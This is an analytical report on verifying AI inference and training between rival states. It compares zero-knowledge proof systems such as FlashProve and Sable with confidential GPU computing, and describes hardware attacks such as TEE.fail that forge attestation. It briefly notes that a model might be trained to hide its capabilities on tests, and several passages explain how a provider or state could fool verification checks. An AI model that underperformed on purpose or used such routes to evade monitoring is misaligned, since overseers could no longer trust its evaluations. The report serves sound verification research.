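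This improves on earlier proofs for AI. According to Solberg, zkLLM and zkGPT, two systems from university researchers, use the large fields of the elliptic curves BLS12-381 and BN254. Any AI prover that relies on BN254 now has the same problem as Tornado Cash. Sable also benefited from the bad news about security conjectures in 2025, because it uses only proven bounds and still reaches about 103 bits of security.

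AI provers can reuse some of the GPU code that blockchain companies wrote. These companies built fast routines for hashing, multiplying points on elliptic curves, and the number-theoretic transform, which converts polynomials from one form to another. But AI provers spend much of their time on sumcheck and on lookups over tables too big for memory. Solberg generated new GPU routines for Sable's equations instead of taking them from a library.

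Specialised chips have carried over least to neural networks. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty representative accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs, including designs for GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom chips. Only three had been tested on machine learning, all on convolutional networks, an older design used mostly for images. None of the twenty had been tested on a transformer.

Most of these designs speed up only one operation, which may not help much. If an operation takes 40 per cent of the proving time, a chip that does it ten times faster cuts the total by only 36 per cent. Memory can matter more than speed. Xia and colleagues found that a proof of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a 13-billion-parameter model failed on a 40-gigabyte card but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Customers who wanted to run AI models paid for those bigger cards, so in this case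 they have helped AI proofs more than the makers of proving chips have.

Blockchain companies had no reason to write a circuit for softmax, a function used in neural networks, so that work needed other funding. The money for the 2026 systems came from Anthropic, MoonMath.ai and investors in the start-up Attestable. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference (inference means running a trained model).

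### FlashProve

FlashProve requires the provider to first commit to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. After finishing each reply, the provider can produce a proof for that request that reveals nothing about the weights.

Anthropic's team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are active at a time. The prover does work only for the active parameters. It also copies the weights from host memory to the GPU in pieces, so it can run on one 80-gigabyte H100 with about 290 gigabytes of host memory.

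Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Proving took on average 72 times as much GPU time as running the model on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one other system had already proved output from Maverick, but took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, though the two teams may have used different hardware.

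The system reaches 110 tokens per second only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, the rate is 17 tokens per second. The overhead factor of 72 is relative to the time vLLM takes to process a finished text in one pass. Models generate text more slowly than they process it, so the overhead relative to generating a reply is probably lower.

A more important limit, which Solberg points out, is that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one that the committed model ranks highest after the text in the window. A different model could have written everything before that token, although Anthropic describes the purpose as proving that a model produced each response. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it accepts tokens that weren't the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling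 that chatbots normally use to choose their words, and it still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Solberg makes a competing product, but these claims can be checked against FlashProve's public code.

The window holds at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Many prompts are longer than that before the model has written anything.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped write FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic's team proved the protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. A state relying on FlashProve would have to check for itself that they do, although an AI inspectorate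 could use the Lean verifier and accept the slower speed.

One use Anthropic suggests is letting regulators confirm that chips are serving models to users, for example under rules that limit the pace of AI development. A proof can't do this alone, because a country could generate the proofs on a small cluster while using the data centre under inspection to train a new model.

### Comparing the systems

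Proving time per token, divided by the number of active parameters, gives a rough comparison. The figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues' review.

| System | Model and hardware | Time per token | Time per token per billion active parameters | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13-billion-parameter model, one A100 | 392 ms | 30 ms | One pass of the model over 2,048 tokens |
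| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, CPU server | 345 ms | 2,800 ms | Every token of a generated text |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 19 ms | 0.6 ms | The output came from the committed model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100, 24 requests at once | 9 ms | 0.5 ms | By default, the model's top choice for one token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 23 ms | 0.7 ms | Every token of a reply, including sampling and where it stops |

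The three newest systems are about equally fast by this measure, and 40 to 60 times faster than zkLLM. Some of that gap comes from hardware, since zkLLM ran on an A100, which is two generations older than the card Sable uses. DeepProve scores very poorly, partly because it ran on ordinary processors, but it was an early system to prove whole generated texts instead of single passes.

Sable proves the most. Its proofs cover the random sampling, with a seed the provider didn't choose, and it handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, compared with 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. These ratios don't show which prover is faster, because Solberg measured Sable against his own serving program and Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM.

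Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the values inside the model, and Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The proofs are also large, at about 135 MiB for a 4,096-token request. Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle files of that size. Sable would be of little use to country A, which wants to hide its weights from country B, until someone adds a layer that hides them.

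Attestable announced a $20 million seed round in August. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results and limits the text to 16,000 tokens. It reports 53 tokens per second when handling one request at a time, three times FlashProve's speed in that setting, on a model with almost twice as many active parameters. Its proofs are small, at 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. If these results hold up, Attestable has the best combination of speed, text length and proof size. But the figures come from the company's own post, which is weaker evidence than the code that Anthropic and MoonMath.ai have released.

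Until recently, proving overhead was much higher, even on small models. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT on a 192-core machine, where producing 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own system, which splits the model into sections that different processors can prove simultaneously, was up to 6.84 times faster. At that speed, proving would still take more than 200 times as long as producing the tokens.

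Most of these systems also assume that the verifier knows the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. Leading AI companies usually keep the architecture secret, so a state using these proofs would have to reveal it.

### The integer model isn't the model that people use

All the systems in the table prove statements about an integer version of a model. Companies serve the floating-point version, and the two don't always give the same answer.

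Solberg gave Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original the same Wikipedia text and compared the next token each ranked highest. They disagreed at 13.7 per cent of positions. He reports that FlashProve's integer version disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. When two models generate text freely, they continue from different texts after their first disagreement. If disagreements were independent, Sable's version would match the original for 20 tokens in a row only about 5 per cent of the time.

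The integer version may perform about as well as the original. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals. But the integer version is still a different model, which matters if an agreement allows country A to run only models that have passed certain safety tests. If the tests used the floating-point version, a proof about the integer version doesn't quite show that A complied.

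One solution is for A to serve the integer version to its users and have that version tested, as Solberg's design requires. The proof then covers exactly what users receive, but A has to replace its serving software, and a company that has spent years tuning that software for speed will be reluctant to do so. A treaty could force the change, but ordinary customers probably couldn't.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts another approach, which is to prove something about the floating-point computation itself. Song is an independent researcher, and his project isn't Anthropic's, despite the name. He argues that an honest provider running a normal floating-point model will sometimes be unable to produce a proof about the integer version, because the two have diverged. That failure would look like cheating to an inspector. It would also leak information, since whether a proof fails depends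 on values inside the model that are supposed to be secret.

In Song's scheme, the normal software runs unchanged while a recorder saves the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The prover then commits to this record, and a random process picks some of the blocks. For each one, the prover shows that the output follows from the recorded input, within the rounding error the hardware can cause. Rounding errors don't build up because every check starts from the recorded input. Song tested the error limits on five models and about 3.8 million blocks and rows, with no false alarms.

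Random checks give a weaker guarantee than proving the whole computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. Song wants a cheater to have less than a 1 in 2^40 chance of success even after 2^64 attempts. With σ at one half, the default, this takes 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in total. The default therefore doesn't guarantee this level of protection against a provider who skips less than half the computation in each reply. Lowering σ to one tenth takes 2,073 checks in total and makes proving about 6.6 times as expensive.

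Song argues that real cheats are coarse. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets every block wrong, which the checks will catch. This argument is reasonable for a company trying to save money, but less reassuring for a state that has the resources to design a cheat around the rules. Song explicitly excludes such cheats. One of them, which blanks out the earlier part of the text in all layers above a certain point, could save about 70 per cent of the work of processing the prompt. The prototype is also far behind the others in scale. A proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

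### Proving a sample of the answers

Nobody has to prove every answer. If proving an answer costs 80 times as much as running the model, proving one answer in a thousand adds 8 per cent to the computing bill (0.001 × 80), and proving one in a hundred adds 80 per cent.

Sampling works here as it does for records from network taps. If a provider sends 1 per cent of requests to an unapproved model, the chance that 300 randomly chosen responses include at least one from that model is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 47 minutes to prove 300 responses of 1,024 tokens. With Sable, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19. Detecting a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 proofs, which would cost roughly $1,900 with Sable.

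So the overhead that makes these proofs too expensive for everyday use hardly matters to an inspector. But the 95 per cent figure holds only if the provider can't predict which responses the inspector will choose. The provider has to commit to a list of all its responses before the inspector chooses. The inspector also has to know that the list is complete, because a response left off it can't be sampled. Confirming that takes something like the network taps described earlier.

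The calculation also assumes that a proof fails whenever the response came from the wrong model. With FlashProve's default setting, the proof can still pass, because a substitute model will often choose the same token as the approved one. If the two models agree 70 per cent of the time, each check catches a substituted response only 30 per cent of the time, and the inspector needs about 1,000 samples instead of 300.

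A bigger problem is that checks can fail even when the provider is honest. Suppose the provider serves the ordinary 16-bit version and the inspector checks FlashProve's integer version, and the two disagree 6.8 per cent of the time. About 20 of the 300 checks would then fail without any cheating. Cheating on 1 per cent of responses would add at most about three failures, which is less than the normal random variation in the number of honest failures. The true rate of honest failures might be lower, since models usually give their top choice of token a higher probability in their own replies than in Wikipedia text. But random sampling in the chatbot would raise the rate, because it would often select a token other than the model's top choice. Spot checks on 300 responses therefore need a provider that serves the integer version exactly, or a proof like Song's that allows for rounding.

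Recomputation can check the same sample for about the cost of running the model, if both sides trust a facility with the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes a design for parties that distrust each other, tentatively prefers to evaluate evidence inside isolated facilities and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a plan B "if and when they mature". Proofs would remove the need for such a facility, which may well be more expensive than proofs at $19 for a basic check. But a facility can examine things that nobody has yet written a circuit for.

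### Training is still out of reach

A proof of a training run has to cover every step, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. In each step, the training program runs the model on some text, works backwards from the model's errors to calculate how each weight contributed to them, and adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights.

The closest results are for low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues list two systems. On one A100, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and can combine the steps into a single certificate for the whole run. At those speeds, 1,000 steps would take VeriLoRA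 34 to 69 hours and VFT five to nine hours, which is usable for a small fine-tuning job.

Zero-knowledge proving isn't usable for training a large model from scratch. With a thousandfold overhead, a training run that used $10 million of computing would cost about $10 billion to prove. Full training is also harder to prove than low-rank adaptation because all the weights change. Sampling helps less with training than with answers. Proving one training step in a thousand would double the cost of the run, compared with the 8 per cent extra for answers, and a few bad steps that the sample missed could still affect the final model.

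Older results on full training are no more encouraging. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image model. It also cites work in which proving that a training run had protected the privacy of its data could take around 100 hours on a standard set of small images.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving what a finished model can do instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting score, which could measure a capability, fairness between groups or how often the model refuses harmful requests. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds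 for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, not a proof of a complete model.

zkLLMPoT could be useful for agreements that forbid models with certain abilities, but it protects only the trainer's secrets. The auditor has to let the trainer read the test texts, which may be unacceptable if they concern biological weapons. The auditor also can't safely reuse those texts on a later model. A proof that the model scored badly doesn't rule out that its developer trained it to hide what it can do. The score also doesn't reveal how much computing or what data the training used, so zkLLMPoT can't check compliance with a limit on either.

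## Why do cloud customers pay for confidential GPU computing?

Generating a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's answer takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the answer. Confidential computing slows a well-configured server by only a few per cent, so it is practical for everyday work, and some companies use it that way.

### Who buys it

Regulated firms want to rent GPUs without letting the cloud provider read their data. A hospital, for example, doesn't want the provider's administrators to be able to copy its patient records. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists European data protection law and US health and banking privacy laws among the reasons for demand. Microsoft's Azure began renting out confidential H100s in September 2024, and Google Cloud offers them too.

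None of those laws specifically requires confidential computing, and NVIDIA warns customers that using it doesn't certify a workload as compliant. Concern about privacy also doesn't automatically become demand for confidential GPUs, because companies can protect their data in other ways. They can limit their use of advanced AI models, as even NVIDIA does to protect its intellectual property, according to a report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. They can also insist on a contract that forbids the AI provider from keeping their data, or run an open model in their own building.

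Model owners want to protect their weights when their models run on other people's machines. A bank may refuse to send its data to an AI company, and the AI company may refuse to put its weights on the bank's servers. NVIDIA offers confidential computing as the solution. The AI company keeps control of the weights, while the bank decides what data goes in and where the answers go. Countries A and B have a very similar double secrecy problem, so this commercial use probably helps AI verification most.

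In April 2026 NVIDIA described a preview of Google's Gemini models running on protected Blackwell GPUs at sites the customer chooses. The AI company Cohere sells a similar service, Model Vault Encrypted, which its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. On 21 October NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, for AI developers that rent whole servers and want to manage all the software on them. Cohere plans to add it to Model Vault, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

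Anthropic has worked on confidential inference since at least June 2025, when it published a design paper, *Confidential Inference Systems*, with the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). According to Irregular, the aims are to secure model weights and keep users' data private. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that these aims support each other, because a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' questions to steal the weights.

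Consumer platforms want to promise their users privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and until 2026 it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use NVIDIA GPUs (Dawson 2026, *Apple and NVIDIA Partner on Apple’s Third Generation of Private Cloud Compute*). NVIDIA says these are Blackwell chips running on Google Cloud. Google's own service, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025, uses Google's TPU chips instead.

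Apple is an unusually demanding buyer. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards it adds to confidential computing. The company keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system and publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. An AI inspectorate would want all of these safeguards, especially not having to trust a single chip maker.

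### How a confidential job starts

A confidential GPU can't work alone. It needs an Intel or AMD processor that can also isolate data, and the two have to establish trust in each other before anyone sends them a secret. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe most of the sequence:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU loads only firmware, its built-in control software, that NVIDIA has signed. It also shuts off the debugging ports and performance counters that could reveal what it is doing.
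2. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer made of software that runs inside the physical one. It encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never holds, and takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU. Each side sends the other a number derived from a secret of its own, and each can then calculate the same key. An eavesdropper who sees both numbers can't.
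4. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, using a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine.
5. A verification service compares both reports with known good values. NVIDIA runs one such service, and Intel (2026) offers one that checks the CPU and GPU together.
6. If the reports pass, a server known as a key broker releases the key that decrypts the model, as NVIDIA explains. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.
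7. When the job ends, the GPU clears its memory and the session keys disappear.

While the job runs, the GPU can't read the CPU's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in ordinary shared memory called the bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so if an attacker records a message and resends it, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

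### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA first released confidential computing in 2023, for its Hopper-generation H100 GPU. It protected one GPU at a time, which wasn't enough for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 397-billion-parameter model take up 397 GB, so the weights alone need five H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

NVIDIA then added a mode that places eight H100s or H200s in one confidential virtual machine, together with the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The operator's software still can't read the model, but someone who attached the right equipment to those links might be able to.

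The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs. GPUs running a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and with Blackwell a customer can spread the model over a whole server without sending those results unencrypted.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protection from a server to a rack. It encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has since entered production. NVIDIA advertises near-native speed for the rack, but the detailed tests below cover at most one server.

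### What it costs in speed

The most thorough tests are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The researchers ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks, models and GPUs on one server with eight Blackwell B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if people think the technology is fast, but they also published some very unflattering results.

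In measurements, confidential mode hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from the encrypted channel through which the CPU sends commands, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In one test, generating the next token for each of eight requests took about 185 commands and 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode. Confidential mode added 2.3 milliseconds, about the sum of 185 delays of 12 microseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

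Better software removes most of this loss. It can record a long series of commands and send them to the GPU as one, and it can copy finished tokens to the CPU in the background so the GPU doesn't have to wait. With these changes, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 typically lost about 1 per cent of its throughput. But background copying wasn't yet standard in the main serving programs, so a customer who only switches on confidential mode could lose more than a third.

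Encrypting data between GPUs cut the speed of those links by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove that slowdown. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so the slowdown has less effect on overall speed when the answer is long. For 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the overall loss of speed fell from 14 per cent with 256-token answers to 1 per cent with 2,048-token answers.

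*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests done at Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. The team ran models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on a machine with one H100, rented from Google Cloud. In July 2026, NVIDIA published its own test of the B300, a newer and faster Blackwell chip, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

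| Test | Hardware and software | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15 to 17 per cent of throughput |
| Khan, Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34 to 39 per cent of throughput |
| Khan, Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | About 1 per cent, at worst 6.5 |
| Khan, Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, improved software | 1.5 per cent for long answers |
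| Khan, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, improved software | About 3 per cent for long answers |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, improved software | 1 to 7.5 per cent of throughput |
| Khan, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Each step takes 11 to 13 per cent longer |

The rows for the H100 and B200 don't show which chip handles confidential mode better, because the models, software and workloads were all different. The training figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, confidential mode lengthened each training step by 24 per cent.

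NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance for confidential GPU computing. In its own table, the loss was 2 per cent or less in only two of fourteen settings and averaged 3.9 per cent, so 96 per cent would have been a fairer headline figure. The average loss is still small, and it roughly matches what Khan and his co-authors found on eight B200s.

### Bought by customers or bundled by NVIDIA?

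The best evidence of demand would be how much extra customers pay for confidential mode, or how many GPU-hours they run in it. There seem to be no good public figures for either.

If a cloud provider charges the same rent with confidential mode on or off, the slowdown still raises the customer's cost per token. A customer who gets the H100 results above pays 18 to 21 per cent more, so anyone who left confidential mode on must have valued the protection at least that much. On a well-tuned server of eight B200s, the extra cost is only about 3 per cent, so leaving it on is much weaker evidence of how strongly the customer cares about protection.

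Lists of adopters are weak evidence of customer demand. Tech Edition names eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud. The list shows that these providers expect some customers to want it, but not how many do. Apple's use of confidential computing is better evidence, because Apple did a lot of its own engineering and put the technology into a consumer product.

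Chip sales are almost no evidence of demand for confidential computing, because NVIDIA builds it into its Blackwell data-centre chips and customers who only want speed get it too. OpenAI serves ChatGPT from racks of these chips on Google Cloud, but it would have needed fast chips with or without confidential computing. The feature is also off by default, though an NVIDIA profile of Vidhya Krishnan, one of its lead hardware architects, mentions that she looks forward to that changing.

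NVIDIA's choices also suggest that most buyers put speed first. It left the links in its eight-GPU Hopper systems unencrypted to make them faster. When it encrypted those links in Blackwell, it mainly advertised how little speed customers would lose. Khan et al. expect that most operators would go without confidentiality if it halved throughput.

So the chip features are probably mostly bundled, while customers have paid more directly for the services built on them. NVIDIA can spread the design cost over every chip it sells, including those whose owners never switch the feature on. This happens to help AI verification, because an agreement could require confidential mode on many chips already in data centres without replacing them. But it also makes the feature depend heavily on NVIDIA's decisions.

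### What a verifier can use now

Country B can use today's products to test country A's model as Baker and colleagues propose. Each side would release its encrypted data only to a program that both have inspected. For a model that fits on one Blackwell server, the test would take only slightly longer than usual. A FlashProve proof of the same answers wouldn't hide B's questions from A.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the model, however. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum thought the report covered the firmware, the driver and whether confidential mode is on, and asked whether it could also identify the program or model. B would have to get that information from the CPU's report, which contains the fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine. If that software includes a fingerprint of the approved weights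 and loads only weights that match it, a valid report shows which model the machine can run.

This works only if B can trust the software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and attacks in which the model's owner supplies malicious software for the virtual machine. A commercial customer can often accept that, because the model's owner wants to protect its weights and reputation. In an arms-control setting, the model's owner is the party under suspicion, so B's engineers would need to read every line of code and build the program themselves to confirm that the fingerprint matches.

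They can't do the same for everything underneath it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works because the system is proprietary, complex and hard to inspect. Apple has improved this somewhat, since Google Cloud describes the host software for Apple's servers as open source, but that doesn't make the GPU any easier to inspect.

Confidential mode can also make some checks harder. It would hide a forbidden training run from the cloud provider just as well as it hides a hospital's records. With the performance counters off, the provider loses one way to tell what kind of work a customer is doing, though power sensors would still work.

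### Training compute is still unmeasured

An agreement might limit how much compute A can use to train a model. The reports described above don't measure how much compute a job uses. According to NVIDIA, attestation usually happens once, at startup, so a report looks the same whether the job then runs for a minute or a month.

A program in the confidential virtual machine could meter training compute by counting the tokens and signing the total at the end. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^24 operations. A could still copy the weights to an unmonitored machine and continue training there, so B would also need either a rule that the signed program never releases the weights or a record of every later run that used them.

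Large training runs also need more than one server. Network cards normally write data straight into GPU memory, but confidential mode blocks this on the system that Khan and his co-authors tested. Data has to go through the CPU at both ends, and the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 GB per second. If a GPU had to send 25 GB to another server in each training step, the transfer would take at least 2.5 seconds, compared with half a second over a direct 400-gigabit connection. They didn't measure training or inference across servers, so the real slowdown is unknown.

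Newer hardware may fix this with a standard called TDISP, which lets a GPU or network card join the protected environment directly, without bounce buffers. Blackwell GPUs support TDISP when the CPU does too, but the necessary support hadn't shipped for the test server. AI companies have a good reason to pay for faster confidential training, because they want to protect their weights during training as well as afterwards, but this gives them no reason to pay for a meter that reports their training compute to a rival government.

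## Would commercial confidential computing hold up between rival states?

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that with a TEE, one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. For a hospital that rents a cloud server, those parties might be Microsoft, Intel and the hospital. The hospital doesn't have to trust Microsoft's administrators, because Intel designed the protection and has no reason to help Microsoft read medical records.

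Between rival states, one government may control several of these parties. Country A owns the data centre and may be able to give orders to the cloud company, the chip designer and the factory. Country B suspects country A of cheating, yet the TEE still has to protect each side's secrets from the other.

A threat model states which attackers and attacks a system is meant to withstand. The treaty threat model differs from the cloud one on almost every point:

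| What the verifier relies on | Cloud customer | Country B checking country A | What A gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's signing keys | The vendor has no reason to misuse them | A's government may be able to demand them | Forged reports, with no tampering at the site |
| Firmware | The vendor signs only honest versions | A may get the vendor to sign a special one | A chip that ignores the rules but passes attestation |
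| The supply chain | The vendor's checks catch tampering | A may control the factory or the delivery | Hidden access from before the first inspection |
| The building | A reputable company guards it | A owns it | Stolen keys, forged reports and B's test questions |
| Limited time | A thief has to avoid the operator's staff | A can practise for years and ruin machines | Attacks too slow or destructive for a thief |

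### What the vendors exclude

NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, says that confidential computing covers "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". One of its goals is to stop interposers from leaking data or code. An interposer is a device inserted into a connection to watch or change what passes through. The connections the paper mentions are PCIe, which links the processor to the GPU, and DDR, which links the processor to its main memory.

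NVIDIA can encrypt the first of these itself, but it leaves the second to the processor makers, who exclude this kind of attack. AMD (2020) treats its own chips as "fully trusted" and puts attacks on the memory connection of a running machine out of scope, calling them "very complex". In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) rates its server processors against physical attacks. Their standard mode keeps data partially confidential but does not stop an attacker from altering it or replacing it with old data (replay). A stronger mode on some chips adds partial protection against alteration.

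NVIDIA's marketing is less careful. In an article on its developer site, NVIDIA tells customers that the TEE blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers". A customer who read only that article would expect much more protection than Intel and AMD promise.

Some of the exclusions cover attacks that don't require physical access. Whoever runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, can observe a protected program's behaviour and sometimes infer secrets from it. After researchers released a toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD's *SNPeek* notice classed the techniques as known and out of scope. In a treaty setting, A would run the hypervisor and could use such leaks to learn about B's tests.

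### What an owner can do with a server

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that a server's owner could carry out by placing an interposer on the memory connection. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the results included reading and changing protected memory on Intel machines and falsifying attestation on AMD ones.

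The third attack, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, works on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with Intel's highest trust rating, and with that key they could sign a false report on any processor. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

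The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. They could present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, so they didn't have to break into a GPU. This is probably the worst result for B, because A could keep a few compliant machines to supply reports while using the rest of the hall to train a forbidden model.

The team also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even when a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor was on.

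None of these attacks works over the internet, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. An ordinary thief would have to both get into a guarded building and control the server's software, but A already has both kinds of access.

B could limit the damage by accepting reports only from a list of processors it knows are at the site. Each stolen key would then work for only one server. But a site with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If stealing each key took 15 minutes, one team working around the clock would need about 13 days, which is a short time for a state that owns the building for years.

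Neither processor vendor disputed the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research doesn't change its earlier position, which was the same as AMD's.

### Why the vendors haven't fixed it

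The attacks exploit how servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes, so someone who watches for long enough can learn about the data from the repetition.

Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness. It kept a tree of counters that showed whether anyone had altered the data or put back an old copy. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Intel engineers (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2021), explains why Intel removed the tree. The processor had to fetch several levels of the tree from memory to check one piece of data, and the tree took up space. Each extra level multiplied the amount of memory the tree could protect by eight. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. That 2,048-fold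 increase would have taken four more levels.

Intel chose speed and capacity over protection against replay and physical attacks on integrity. Its engineers' comparison of the two designs marks both protections "Yes" for the old one and "No" for the new one. To meet commercial demand, Intel removed protections that a treaty verifier would want.

Cloud customers had little reason to object to the weaker design, since they already trusted the provider to guard the building. A stronger design would raise costs for everyone. If it slowed every server by 5 per cent, a provider with 100,000 servers would need about 5,300 more to do the same work.

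AMD's choices suggest that the cost of a fix matters more to vendors than the formal threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD called the flaw out of scope but began releasing fixes in December 2025. It refused to fix two attacks on memory, TEE.fail and the one described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The first flaw needed only a firmware update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the memory attacks requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't make these changes by updating existing chips.

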